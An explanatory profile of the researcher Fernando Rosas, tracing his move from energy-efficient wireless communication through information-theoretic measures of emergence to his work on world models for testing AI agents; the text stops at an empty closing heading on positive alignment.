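# Fernando Rosas: his career and his work on information theory, emergence and AI agents

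## What did Fernando Rosas study, and where has he worked?

Fernando E. Rosas, an engineer and mathematician trained in Chile, lectures in computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of Sussex in England. He works in information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, and applies it to systems with many interacting parts. His best-known results are measures of emergence, in which a whole carries information that its parts do not. He began with wireless networks, moved on to complex systems and the brain, and by 2025 had turned to AI safety.

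Readers of AI safety research are most likely to come across Rosas through work on testing AI agents before release. An agent can be tested inside a world model, which simulates how an environment responds to the agent's actions, but accurate simulations take a lot of computation. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied how far a designer can simplify a world model before the agent could tell the difference. They found that the models that need the least computation are not the easiest to interpret.

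### Music, mathematics and a doctorate in Santiago

Rosas took all his degrees at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC), in Santiago. His biography at the Orpheus Instituut, a Belgian centre for research in music, lists a BA in music composition with a minor in philosophy (2002), a BSc in mathematics (2006), and a master's and PhD in engineering sciences (2012). He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium.

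His music degree covered contemporary composition and jazz improvisation, according to *Fernando Rosas*, a profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety research programme. *Dr. Fernando Rosas De Andraca*, a page on ScholarLink, a site for prospective students, describes how modern art raised questions that pushed him towards philosophy, which led him to pure mathematics, which in turn led him to electrical engineering. PUC's mathematics department gave him its prize for the best academic record in his year, and in 2008 CONICYT, then Chile's national research agency, gave him a doctoral fellowship.

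He wrote his thesis, "Energy efficient wireless communications", at PUC under Christian Oberli, according to CONICYT's profile of Oberli. The two men wrote papers together on the subject in 2012.

In *Modulation and SNR optimization for achieving energy-efficient communications over short-range fading channels*, Rosas and Oberli (2012) questioned, for short distances, the common assumption that the simplest ways of encoding data in a radio signal use the least energy. A radio sends data as a stream of symbols, and the engineer chooses how many different symbols the transmitter may use. The simplest scheme, binary phase-shift keying, has two, so each symbol carries one bit. With sixteen, each symbol carries four bits, but the symbols are harder to tell apart in noise, so the transmitter needs more power to keep errors down. At short range, however, the signal itself takes little energy, and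 much of the battery's charge powers electronics that must stay on throughout the transmission. A larger set of symbols shortens the transmission, so the electronics can switch off sooner.

In a conference paper of the same year, *Modulation Optimization for Achieving Energy Efficient Communications over Fading Channels*, Rosas and Oberli, under their full surnames (Rosas de Andraca and Oberli Graf, 2012), calculated that the best choice of symbols extends the life of a typical low-power transceiver by up to 600% on short links, compared with binary phase-shift keying. Rosas returns to the same type of problem in his work on AI, which is to find the least of a limited resource that a device needs to do its task. The resource was battery charge in the 2012 paper and is the memory of a simulated environment in *AI in a vat*.

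### Sensor networks in Leuven

After his doctorate, Rosas stayed at PUC for a time as a researcher in its Wireless System Laboratory. All his papers up to then dealt with radio links. But the Santa Fe Institute's *Fernando Rosas*, a participant profile for a 2013 summer school on complex systems in Chile, lists his main interest as "Information Dynamics", a theory of how information evolves and flows through physical systems.

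Rosas next worked in Belgium. The entry *Fernando Rosas* in the Belgian research register researchportal.be lists him in the microelectronics and sensors division of KU Leuven's electrical engineering department from 18 March 2014 to 29 February 2016. Much of his work there concerned wireless acoustic sensor networks, in which battery-powered microphones share the sound they pick up by radio. Sending each bit uses energy, so designers have to balance sound quality against battery life. A 2015 conference paper he wrote with Alexander Bertrand, Marc Moonen and others studied this trade-off in systems that clean up recorded speech.

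Another Leuven paper, *Optimizing the Code Rate of Energy-Constrained Wireless Communications With HARQ* (Rosas, Demo Souza and colleagues, 2016), looked for the code rate that suits a device with limited energy. The code rate is the share of transmitted bits that carry the message rather than the check bits used to repair errors. When a receiver can't decode a message, it requests a repeat, and each repeat drains the battery. Adding check bits lets the receiver repair more errors itself and request fewer repeats, but the coding takes computation, which also uses energy.

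Rosas applied this kind of analysis widely, as shown by the publication list on Imperial College London's *Fernando Rosas*, a page from his time in the communications laboratory there. The list covers underwater acoustic links, multi-hop relays, cellular systems with coordinated base stations and, from 2016, drones that serve as flying base stations. Some of the listed papers are on other subjects. In April 2015 Rosas and four co-authors presented a paper on "high-order correlations", meaning statistical relations among three or more variables that cannot be found by studying pairs. In January 2016 the same five published a longer treatment, *Understanding Interdependency Through Complex Information Sharing*, in the journal *Entropy*. Two of them, Sofie Pollin and Marian Verhelst, were also his co-authors on the Leuven wireless papers. So his turn towards complex systems started inside an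 engineering group, while he was still publishing on radio.

### Entropy and mutual information

The 2016 paper and most of Rosas's work since rely on two quantities that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to analyse communication. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since one yes-or-no answer settles how it fell. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report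 removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the friend is describing some other coin, it is zero. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show on its own which of two things causes the other.

In these definitions, X and Y can be the signals that a transmitter sends and a receiver picks up, the activity of two brain regions, or the present and future of a flock of birds. Because the definitions are this general, Rosas was able to take the tools he had learned as an engineer working on noisy channels and use them in neuroscience.

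### Taiwan and Imperial College

From Leuven he went to National Taiwan University. ScholarLink dates that post to 2016 and 2017 and describes it as a return to theoretical questions after his work on sensor design in Leuven. The dates fit the gap between the end of his entry in the Belgian register and his arrival in London. In 2017 he published a paper with J.-H. Hsiao and K.-C. Chen on information cascades, which occur when people decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose, until they start to copy the crowd and disregard their own evidence. Another paper that year, in the proceedings of a conference on complex networks, applied this kind of social learning to sensor networks as a defence against falsified data. Both papers are about the collective behaviour of simple decision-makers.

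Rosas came to Imperial College London in 2017 on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Individual Fellowship, a European Union grant that pays for researchers to work in another country. An entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded projects, is almost certainly his. The fellow's name is not given, but the host is Imperial, the grant was awarded under the 2015 call, and the subject is the one he had begun studying in Leuven. The grant listed there was worth €183,454.80. Its topic was synergy, information that several variables give together but none gives alone, as opposed to redundancy, information that each of several variables gives on its own. The plan included theoretical work and applications to privacy in biometric databases and to brain activity.

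His publications over the next few years match that plan closely. He published papers in 2018 and 2020 on "perfect sample privacy", where the owner of a database releases useful information about the records as a whole without revealing anything about any single one. He also published work in 2018 and 2019 on the statistics of spike trains, the sequences of electrical pulses that neurons emit.

His biographies give dates a year apart for two of his awards. Imperial's page dates KU Leuven's "F+" scholarship to 2013 and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship to 2016, while the Orpheus Instituut gives 2014 and 2017. He probably won the awards in the earlier years and took them up in the later ones, since he joined Leuven in March 2014 and Imperial in 2017.

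At Imperial he moved away from engineering. While in the communications laboratory, he described his interests as lying between communication theory, complexity science and neuroscience. The Orpheus Instituut's biography, from later in his time at Imperial, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Data Science Institute and the Centre for Psychedelic Research, which studies how drugs such as LSD and psilocybin affect the brain. Its list of his interests omits communication theory and adds data science, AI and cognitive science.

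His publications show the same change. The csauthors.net bibliography page *Fernando Rosas* lists 83 papers from 2012 to 2025, grouped below according to their titles.

| Years | Papers listed | On communication or sensor networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 15 | 15 |
| 2016–2017 | 16 | 14 |
| 2018 | 8 | 5 |
| 2019–2020 | 13 | 2 |
| 2021–2022 | 11 | 3 |
| 2023–2025 | 20 | 0 |

The list is incomplete (it omits the 2015 paper on high-order correlations, for example) and sometimes counts a preprint and its published version separately, so the exact numbers matter less than the trend. The main shift came between 2018 and 2019. A 2018 paper covers self-organisation, which is how order can arise among interacting parts without a central controller, and his first paper on causal emergence appeared in 2020. Studies of the ageing brain followed in 2021 and 2022, along with a comparison of psychedelic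 states with schizophrenia in 2022 and an analysis of brain dynamics under LSD in 2023. He also continued to publish wireless papers with old collaborators until 2022.

### Sussex, Imperial and Oxford

Rosas is now Lecturer in Computer Science and AI in Sussex's School of Engineering and Informatics, and the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science lists him under the same title in *People*. He belongs to that centre, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth directs, and to Sussex AI, the university's network for AI research. Some biographies, such as *Formal approaches to emergence*, written for an Institute of Physics (IOP) event, call him an assistant professor, the usual American name for the same rank. The university's staff pages give no starting date, but he was at Sussex by February 2024, when *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which Seth co-wrote, listed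 its informatics department as his first affiliation.

He is also an honorary research fellow at Imperial and at Oxford, according to a November 2025 speaker's biography in Mind & Life Europe's *MLE Friends Talk with Dr Fernando Rosas* (2025). *AI in a vat* lists his Oxford affiliation as the Center for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing (eudaimonia is Aristotle's word for a life that goes well). It lists his Imperial affiliations as the Centre for Complexity Science and the Center for Psychedelic Research, both within the Department of Brain Sciences. The biography credits him with more than 120 peer-reviewed articles, half of them published after 2020.

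His funders have changed along with his subject. Network Science Institute's *The many faces of emergence* (2025), an announcement of a talk he gave that April, lists the Leuven and Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, then a fellowship from the University of Kent, and finally two backers of his AI safety work, the research organisation PIBBSS and the British funding agency ARIA. MATS says his research recently shifted "fully to AI safety". The University of Sussex's directory of AI researchers still lists his interests as complexity, emergence, information decomposition, time-series analysis and computational neuroscience, but not AI safety.

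## How do Rosas and his collaborators measure emergence?

Rosas and his collaborators call a feature of a whole system emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries alone. Their measures depend on the difference between redundant and synergistic information, which *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a pair of eyes. Either eye alone can see colour, so the two eyes carry that information redundantly. Judging depth by comparing the two views takes both eyes, so this information about depth is synergistic.

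### The O-information

Researchers often study a system by comparing its variables in pairs, which misses synergy. In their 2016 Leuven paper on interdependency, Rosas and colleagues gave the example of two fair coins and their exclusive-or (XOR), a third variable that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero, just as for three unrelated coins. Yet any two determine the third. Rosas and colleagues split a system's total entropy into private, redundant and synergistic information, and found exact formulas for these parts in several special cases.

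Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, took a less ambitious route that works for any number of variables. Their O-information (the O is for "organisational structure") does not give the size of each piece, only the balance between redundancy and synergy. It is the difference between two older quantities:

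- Total correlation = Σ H(X_j) − H(X_1, …, X_n). This is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole set. It measures how strongly the variables constrain one another.
- Dual total correlation = H(X_1, …, X_n) − Σ H(X_j | all the others). This is the entropy of the whole set minus whatever is private to each variable. It measures how much randomness the variables share.

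The O-information is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates, as two cases with three binary variables show.

| Quantity, in bits | Three copies of one fair coin | Two fair coins and their XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate entropies | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of the whole set | 1 | 2 |
| Total correlation | 2 | 1 |
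| Entropy private to each variable | 0 | 0 |
| Dual total correlation | 1 | 2 |
| O-information | +1 | −1 |

The copies have two constraints, because the second and third coins must match the first, but they share only one bit of randomness. The XOR trio has one constraint and shares two bits. Among sets of n binary variables, only n copies of a fair coin reach the maximum of n − 2, and only n − 1 fair coins with their XOR reach the minimum of 2 − n. Values near zero are ambiguous, because redundancy in one part of a system can cancel synergy in another. For example, a copied trio combined with an XOR trio scores zero, as do six unrelated coins.

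Rosas, who has a degree in composition, and his co-authors tested the measure on Baroque music. They treated each voice as a variable in about 40,000 four-note chords from Bach's chorales and 80,000 from Corelli's instrumental works. Bach's chorales had negative O-information, so the four voices constrain one another more as a group than in pairs. Corelli's pieces had positive O-information, mainly because he wrote many of them in three parts, with the viola and cello playing the same bass line. The measure therefore detected a redundancy that musicians already knew about, which is a good sign that it works on real data.

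### Partial information decomposition

The O-information treats all variables alike. A theory of emergence has to ask what the present reveals about the future, so it needs sources and a target. For this Rosas turned to partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. With two sources, it splits the information they give about a target into four pieces:

I(X_1, X_2; Y) = redundancy + unique to X_1 + unique to X_2 + synergy

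If Y is the XOR of two fair coins, each coin alone gives zero bits about Y and the two together give one bit, so all of the information is synergy. Most cases are harder because Shannon's theory gives only three numbers (the information from each source and from both together), which are not enough to determine the four pieces. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they have proposed many. The number of pieces also grows quickly, from four with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four.

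### Causal emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built their theory of causal emergence on this decomposition. The theory concerns features that an observer can compute from the present state of a system's parts, such as the centre of a flock. Philosophers say that such a feature "supervenes" on the parts. A feature V is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries on its own. Someone who knew the state of every part at once would gain nothing from V, because they could compute it from those states.

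The theory also has stricter versions, which require that no pair of parts, or no larger group, carries the information either. Most published results use the weakest version, so a pair of parts might still carry the "emergent" information.

Rosas and his co-authors proved that a system can have an emergent feature if and only if its parts hold synergistic information about its future. They call the amount of this synergy the system's emergence capacity. Computing it means choosing a definition of redundancy, so they also devised a test that avoids the choice:

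Ψ = I(V_t; V_t′) − Σ_j I(X^j_t; V_t′)

Here t is the present, t′ is a later time and X^j is the j-th part. The first term is the amount of information the feature's present value provides about its later value. The sum adds the information each part provides on its own about that later value. It counts everything available from single parts at least once, so if the first term is larger, the feature must provide some information that no single part does. A positive Ψ is therefore enough to establish causal emergence. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts the same information again for each part that holds it.

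One of the paper's examples uses parity, meaning whether a count is even or odd. Three lights, for instance, might each be on or off at random, except that the number of lit lights keeps the same parity from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Seeing one light doesn't help predict the next parity, so the sum over the individual lights is zero. The present parity predicts the next with 90% accuracy, which provides about 0.53 bits of information. Ψ is therefore about 0.53 bits, and parity is causally emergent.

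The parity of the lights shows causal decoupling, in which a collective feature predicts a later collective feature. The parity predicts later parity without predicting any individual light. In this theory, downward causation means that a collective feature predicts an individual part in a way that no single part does. It would occur if the parity of all three lights determined whether the first light came on next, while the other two stayed random. A system can show both effects at once.

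### Tests on simulations and brains

Rosas and his collaborators first tried Ψ on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, known as particles, hold together over time. The researchers set two particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, ran the rule for 1,000 steps and repeated this with different particles and positions. Their feature V listed the types of particle on the grid but not their positions. Ψ came out at 0.58, so the particles passed the test. V's information about any single cell's later state was at most 0.009, compared with 0.99 about its own later value. That suggests causal decoupling but doesn't prove it, because the paper's criterion requires V's information about each single cell to be exactly zero.

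The second test used a standard flocking simulation of ten birds that steer towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest bird. V was the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive when avoidance was moderate and flocks kept forming and breaking up. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and their centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, they circled together and their centre was easy to predict, but so much of the predictive information was present in every bird that Ψ turned negative.

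For the third test, Rosas and his collaborators used public recordings from macaques reaching for objects, made with 64 electrodes on the left side of the brain. They trained a program to estimate the position of the right wrist from the electrode signals, and used this estimate as V. They didn't use the real wrist position because it also depends on brain activity that the electrodes miss, and a feature with outside sources of information can pass the test trivially. Ψ was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive for gaps of up to about 0.2 seconds. When they scrambled the timing of the wrist data and retrained the program, Ψ fell significantly. Each electrode picks up many neurons, so the result does not show that movement signals are emergent relative to single cells.

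*Reconciling emergences* ends with a conjecture that thoughts might be causally decoupled from individual neurons. A later study by Luppi, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* (2023), bears on this conjecture. It compared brain scans of 18 healthy people with those of 21 or 22 patients (the paper gives both figures) who were unresponsive or minimally conscious after severe brain injury. The researchers calculated emergence capacity for every pair among 234 brain regions and averaged the results. The unresponsive and minimally conscious groups both scored significantly lower than the healthy group, but the difference between the two patient groups was not significant (p = 0.072). Computer models built from the patients' brain wiring showed a similar drop, which suggests that damaged connections can cause it.

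However, the drop came from downward causation, and the groups did not differ significantly in causal decoupling. The study therefore links emergence to consciousness but does not support the idea that unconscious patients lose causal decoupling. It was also limited to pairs of regions, because no one yet has a good way to estimate emergence for the whole brain at once.

### Objections and replies

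The most practical objection is that Ψ misses emergence in large systems. Suppose a flock's centre carries 2 bits about its own future, and each of ten birds carries the same 0.3 bits about that future. Ψ subtracts those 0.3 bits once for each bird, giving 2 − 3 = −1, even though single birds account for only 0.3 of the 2 bits.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding back the information that Ψ subtracts too many times. Their first correction takes the information common to all n parts and adds it back n − 1 times, which raises the score in the example to 1.7 bits. In the simulated flock with no avoidance, it raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. They also analysed films of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish. The schools look like a clear case of collective behaviour, and the correction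 raised their average score from −0.01 to 0.98.

The correction needs a definition of redundancy, which Ψ was designed to avoid. Sas and her co-authors used a simple one, in which the amount of information that all the parts share about the target equals the smallest amount that any part gives. This treats parts that give equal amounts of information as fully redundant, even if the information is different. If all the birds in a flock are equally informative, the corrected score is the centre's information about its own future minus one bird's information about that future, which is a much easier test to pass. Sas and colleagues answer that the various definitions tend to give similar results in practice. But their full correction gives the tightly circling flock a higher score than the loose one, which reverses the 2020 finding that emergence peaks between order and disorder. They want to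 explore more settings before drawing a firm conclusion.

The field has no agreed measure of redundancy. Rosas and his co-authors argue that a positive Ψ is valid under any definition that meets a few basic conditions. The brain-injury study did need a definition, so the authors checked their results with a second one. "Shannon invariants", a 2025 paper by Aaron Gutknecht, Rosas, Mediano, Michael Wibral and others, offers a more general way round the problem. It gives a common name to measures such as Ψ and the O-information, which need only ordinary mutual information and entropy. These measures are practical for large systems, but they measure the balance between synergy and redundancy rather than the amount of each.

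Another objection is that the results depend on what counts as a part. The information two coins carry about their XOR, which is whether they differ, is pure synergy. But if the same coins are described by the first coin and whether the two match, the second variable carries all that information alone and the synergy vanishes. Mediano and colleagues accept this and argue that a theory of wholes and parts ought to give different answers for different parts. Their argument is convincing for birds, which are separate whatever the observer does, but less so for brain regions, whose borders researchers draw in different ways. However, the brain-injury study got similar results when it used 129 brain regions instead of 234.

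The word "causal" is also open to challenge, because one thing can predict another without causing it. A barometer reading can predict a storm, but moving the needle won't cause one. Mediano and colleagues reply that the mathematics applies to both experimental and observational data. The results describe cause and effect if the probabilities come from experiments that set the parts' states and certain other conditions hold. With observational data alone, they generally describe only prediction. The macaque recordings and the patients' scans are both observational, so the evidence from brains so far is about prediction.

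### Hoel's and Seth's measures

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had already used the term "causal emergence" for a different idea. In 2013 he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed comparing a system with a coarse-grained version of itself, in which detailed states are merged into fewer, broader ones. Emergence occurs if the present determines the future more strongly in the coarse version. Merging states can't increase the ordinary mutual information between present and future, because it only discards information. Hoel's measure, effective information, therefore treats all the states at each level as equally likely, as if an experimenter had set them at random.

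Hoel and Rosas use "emergence" for different properties, so their theories can disagree about the same system. One example is a system with four states. From any of the first three it jumps at random to one of those three, and it never leaves the fourth. Its effective information is about 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states into one makes the future certain and raises the figure to 1 bit, so the system is emergent by Hoel's measure. If the system is a single component, it can't be emergent in Rosas's theory, which requires at least two parts. The three lights give the opposite result. Their effective information is 0.53 bits for both their eight detailed states and their parity, so they aren't emergent by Hoel's measure, but they are in Rosas's theory because Ψ is positive.

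Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's method treats all states as equally likely, which gives weight to changes that a real system may never make, and that it needs exact transition probabilities, which researchers seldom have. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) adds that the original version worked only for systems with discrete states and time steps. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) defend the approach in *Consilience in Causation*. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and argue that causes can be stronger at large scales across these measures, so the effect does not depend on effective information. Hoel's method also requires researchers to choose a coarse-graining first, and Rosas's approach does not entirely avoid this problem, because Ψ requires someone to propose a feature. Emergence capacity does not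 require a proposed feature, but it is very hard to compute for large systems.

Anil Seth's measure, from 2010, is closer to Rosas's. Seth calls a feature emergent if its past helps to predict its future even when the parts' past is known, and if the parts' past also helps to predict that future. He tested this on simulated flocks, using the centre of mass as the feature, and *Reconciling emergences*, which he co-wrote, uses the same feature. Rosas and his co-authors argue that Seth's first condition mixes unique information with synergy, which their own definition separates.

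### The collaborators

Pedro Mediano is Rosas's closest partner in this work. The April 2020 preprint of *Reconciling emergences* lists the two as equal contributors, and the paper's public code is in Mediano's repository. Mediano was first author of the abstract when the team presented the theory at a neuroscience conference that year (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2020). He was also first author of the 2019 paper that extended partial information decomposition to several targets. The theory uses that extension to separate downward causation from causal decoupling.

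Henrik Jensen, of Imperial's mathematics department, has worked with Rosas and Mediano since at least 2018, when they published *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation*. He also co-wrote the O-information paper, *Reconciling emergences* and the 2026 paper on improved estimators. Michael Gastpar, of the Swiss university EPFL, co-wrote the O-information paper and wrote about O-information again with Rosas and Mediano in 2025. Adam Barrett, a colleague of Seth's at Sussex, worked with them on the 2020 theory. Sas and her co-authors took their definition of redundancy from Barrett's earlier work. Andrea Luppi led the brain-injury study.

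## How did Rosas move from emergence to AI safety?

Rosas came to AI safety through a second theory of emergence. Measures such as Ψ can show that a system has emergent features, but not how the system produces them. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues tried to explain this using ideas from computer science. They gave deep learning as an example of the difficulty, because engineers can inspect every component of a neural network and still not know what happens in it on a larger scale. A year later, Rosas used the same ideas to study how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents.

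### Computational mechanics

The ideas come from computational mechanics, a theory of the smallest set of internal states needed to predict a process as well as possible. Its basic step, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young described in 1989, is to group all the pasts that lead to the same prediction of the future.

Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it prints either digit with equal probability. The machine has infinitely many possible histories, but they fall into two groups, those that end in 0 and those that end in 1. Someone who knows the group can predict the machine's output as well as someone who has the whole printout. These groups are called causal states. Together with the probabilities of moving between them, they make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine).

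Sometimes an observer needs more than the last digit to predict the next one. If a machine prints 1s only in runs of even length, the observer has to know whether the current run has an odd or even number of 1s so far. This machine also has two causal states, but the observer may have to look back many digits to tell which one it is in.

### Software in nature

*Software in the natural world* applies this method to systems with a microscopic and a large-scale level. To predict the large-scale level, a researcher can group either its own pasts or the full microscopic pasts by what they predict about the large-scale future. If both groupings give the same causal states, the microscopic detail adds nothing to the prediction, and Rosas and his co-authors call the large-scale level causally closed. They proved that a level is causally closed exactly when its own past has as much mutual information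 with its future as the whole microscopic past does.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.75q and rises by one with probability 0.25q. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left. A researcher can therefore simulate the count exactly without simulating the molecules, and can control it as well by setting only the count as by setting the position of each molecule.

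Rosas and his co-authors compare such a level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on the electrons in the transistors. Similarly, the later count of molecules depends on the present count and not on where each molecule is. They treat causal closure as sufficient for calling something software. This is a generous standard, since few people would say that a gas runs a program. Even pure noise meets it, because the microscopic past doesn't help to predict it, but they class the computation of noise as trivial because its ε-machine has only one state.

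A more lifelike example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which on-off neurons store patterns in the strengths of their connections. The probability that each neuron switches on depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. These similarity scores therefore form a causally closed level, so a researcher can follow how the network recalls a memory without tracking individual neurons.

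All the examples are models whose rules the researchers already knew. Applying the theory to recordings from a large system, such as a brain, would mean estimating a very large ε-machine from data. Rosas and his co-authors describe this as the main practical obstacle and leave it to future work.

In "The many faces of emergence", a talk he gave several times in 2025, Rosas defends both of his theories. The Network Science Institute's announcement describes his stance as pluralistic and pragmatic. He accepts more than one sense of emergence, as long as each leads to testable hypotheses. One is synergy, which the 2020 theory measures, and the other is a self-contained level of description. According to the announcement, the talk also covers applications to neuroscience and AI safety.

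A system can be emergent in one sense and not the other. The time on one of two unconnected clocks is a self-contained level, but it involves no synergy because that clock alone carries all the information. The centre of a simulated flock can pass the synergy test without being self-contained, since knowing each bird's heading would improve the forecast of where the centre moves. The parity of the three lights is emergent in both senses.

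### AI in a vat

Self-contained levels can be simulated exactly with little computation, and developers need simulations like this to test AI agents in world models. Test results carry over to the real world only if the simulation is accurate, but the computation this requires limits how many rare or dangerous situations developers can try. In *AI in a vat*, which came out in April 2025, Rosas and colleagues applied computational mechanics to this problem.

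The title refers to a thought experiment, best known from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat such convincing signals that the brain can't tell it has no body. An AI agent is in a similar position, because it has only its own actions and the outcomes it receives. Rosas and his co-authors call the probabilities that link every sequence of actions to every sequence of outcomes the "interface". If two world models have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. The designer can then choose between them on other grounds.

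They illustrate this with a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards. The robot sees only the colour of the top card, and it can either move that card to the back or shuffle the deck. A literal model needs a state for every order of the cards, about 6.2 billion in total. They estimate that a model that tracks only colours needs roughly 13², or 169, reasoning that only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle matter. That is too low, because a card moved to the back eventually returns to the top, so the model also has to store the order of the colours. With six cards of one colour and seven of the other, this takes about 3,400 states, still nearly two million times fewer than the literal model.

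#### The model that needs least memory

Merging states that behave identically shrinks a world model without changing its interface. This doesn't always produce the smallest possible model, and Rosas and his co-authors knew of no general method that does. They made more progress by allowing quasi-probabilities, which are weights that add up to 1 like probabilities but can be negative.

A box with two buttons, a lamp and four settings shows how negative weights save memory. In setting A neither button lights the lamp, in B only the left one does, in C only the right one does, and in D both do. After each press the box picks a new setting at random and displays its letter. An ordinary model needs four states. But D behaves like B plus C minus A. If 1 means the lamp lights and 0 means it doesn't, the left button gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the right button gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The designer can therefore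 replace D with weights of 1 on B, 1 on C and −1 on A, which leaves three states.

With quasi-probabilities, a designer can always reduce a finite model to the minimum number of states, and efficient procedures for this exist. The reduced model still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent sees, so the designer can use it to test the agent. But nobody can say what state the simulated world is in, because a weight of −1 can't be read as the chance of being in a state. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Rosas points out that a coarser description can turn quasi-probabilities back into ordinary ones. In the example, merging A and B gives D a weight of 0 on the merged state and 1 on C, which correctly implies that the right button works.

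#### The model that marks what an agent could learn

A researcher who wants to know what an agent could learn needs a different model, the ε-transducer, which is an ε-machine for a process that responds to actions. It groups together all histories of actions and outcomes that predict the same responses to whatever the agent does next. The 3,400-state model of the cards is an example.

Rosas and his co-authors proved that any world model built only from the agent's past reduces to the ε-transducer once its equivalent states are merged. An agent can learn only from its past, so the ε-transducer contains everything about the environment that could help the agent predict. This gives researchers a specific structure to look for inside a trained network. However, a model with hidden states can need less memory than the ε-transducer, which must have a separate state for every distinct set of predictions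 the agent could arrive at.

#### The model that traces causes

A tester can run some world models backwards, from a bad outcome to the states and events that probably came before it, to help find where things went wrong. This works only if the next state and the action just taken together contain everything that the agent's actions can reveal about the previous state.

The card-playing robot's world can fail this condition. If the deck starts in a known order and the robot shuffles it, the new order gives no information about the old one, which can be worked out only from what the robot did earlier. If the robot could only move the front card to the back or the back card to the front, every step could be undone and the model would run backwards.

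For models that can't run backwards, Rosas and his co-authors show how to calculate the probability of each starting state from everything that happened afterwards. They suggest that testers could use this to identify "danger zones", conditions likely to lead to harm later.

#### How far the results go

Rosas and his co-authors describe their main finding as a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Several theorems about different types of model together support this finding, but no single theorem states it. They don't quantify interpretability, so a designer can't use the results to calculate how much memory a given gain in interpretability would require.

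The results also assume that the simplified model reproduces the interface perfectly. A real developer would probably accept small errors for a much simpler model, but the paper leaves approximate models to future work. It does not explain how to obtain an accurate description of a complicated environment. It contains proofs and toy examples but no tests on large systems or trained AI agents. Its conclusions do, however, apply to any agent, whatever its design or training.

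### PIBBSS, ARIA, MATS and XOR Labs

Two organisations supported Rosas's work on *AI in a vat*. One was PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, now called Principles of Intelligence), which brings ideas and researchers from fields that study natural intelligence into AI safety. It launched a programme for longer-term affiliates in January 2024, according to *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Manifund's funding appeal *PIBBSS affiliate program funding* says that the organisation wanted to recruit established academics with neglected expertise, and that this had already worked well in computational mechanics. Rosas was an affiliate by April 2025. His project there is to connect computational mechanics with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

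The other was ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists his project as "A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions". It is one of 22 in the programme's theory strand, which develops mathematical languages for describing world models and safety requirements. The aim is for a computer to check a proof that an AI controller meets its requirements within a given world model. The proof is only as reliable as the world model, so the programme needs models that are accurate and manageable. ARIA has since changed the direction of the £59 million programme, cancelling a planned £18 million strand on machine learning and emphasising the use of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

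By December 2025 Rosas was also a mentor at MATS. According to his profile there, the purpose of the ARIA grant is to find efficient ways to build world models for testing agents before deployment. His 2026 LessWrong profile lists XOR Labs first among his affiliations, ahead of Sussex, Oxford and Imperial, but doesn't describe what XOR Labs does. It lists his interests as abstraction, generalisation, agency and multi-agent systems.

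Neither profile gives his reasons for moving into AI safety. The introduction to *AI in a vat* argues more generally that increasingly advanced autonomous systems bring new risks to safety and human control, and that researchers therefore need methods to ensure people can use them safely.

### Positive alignment

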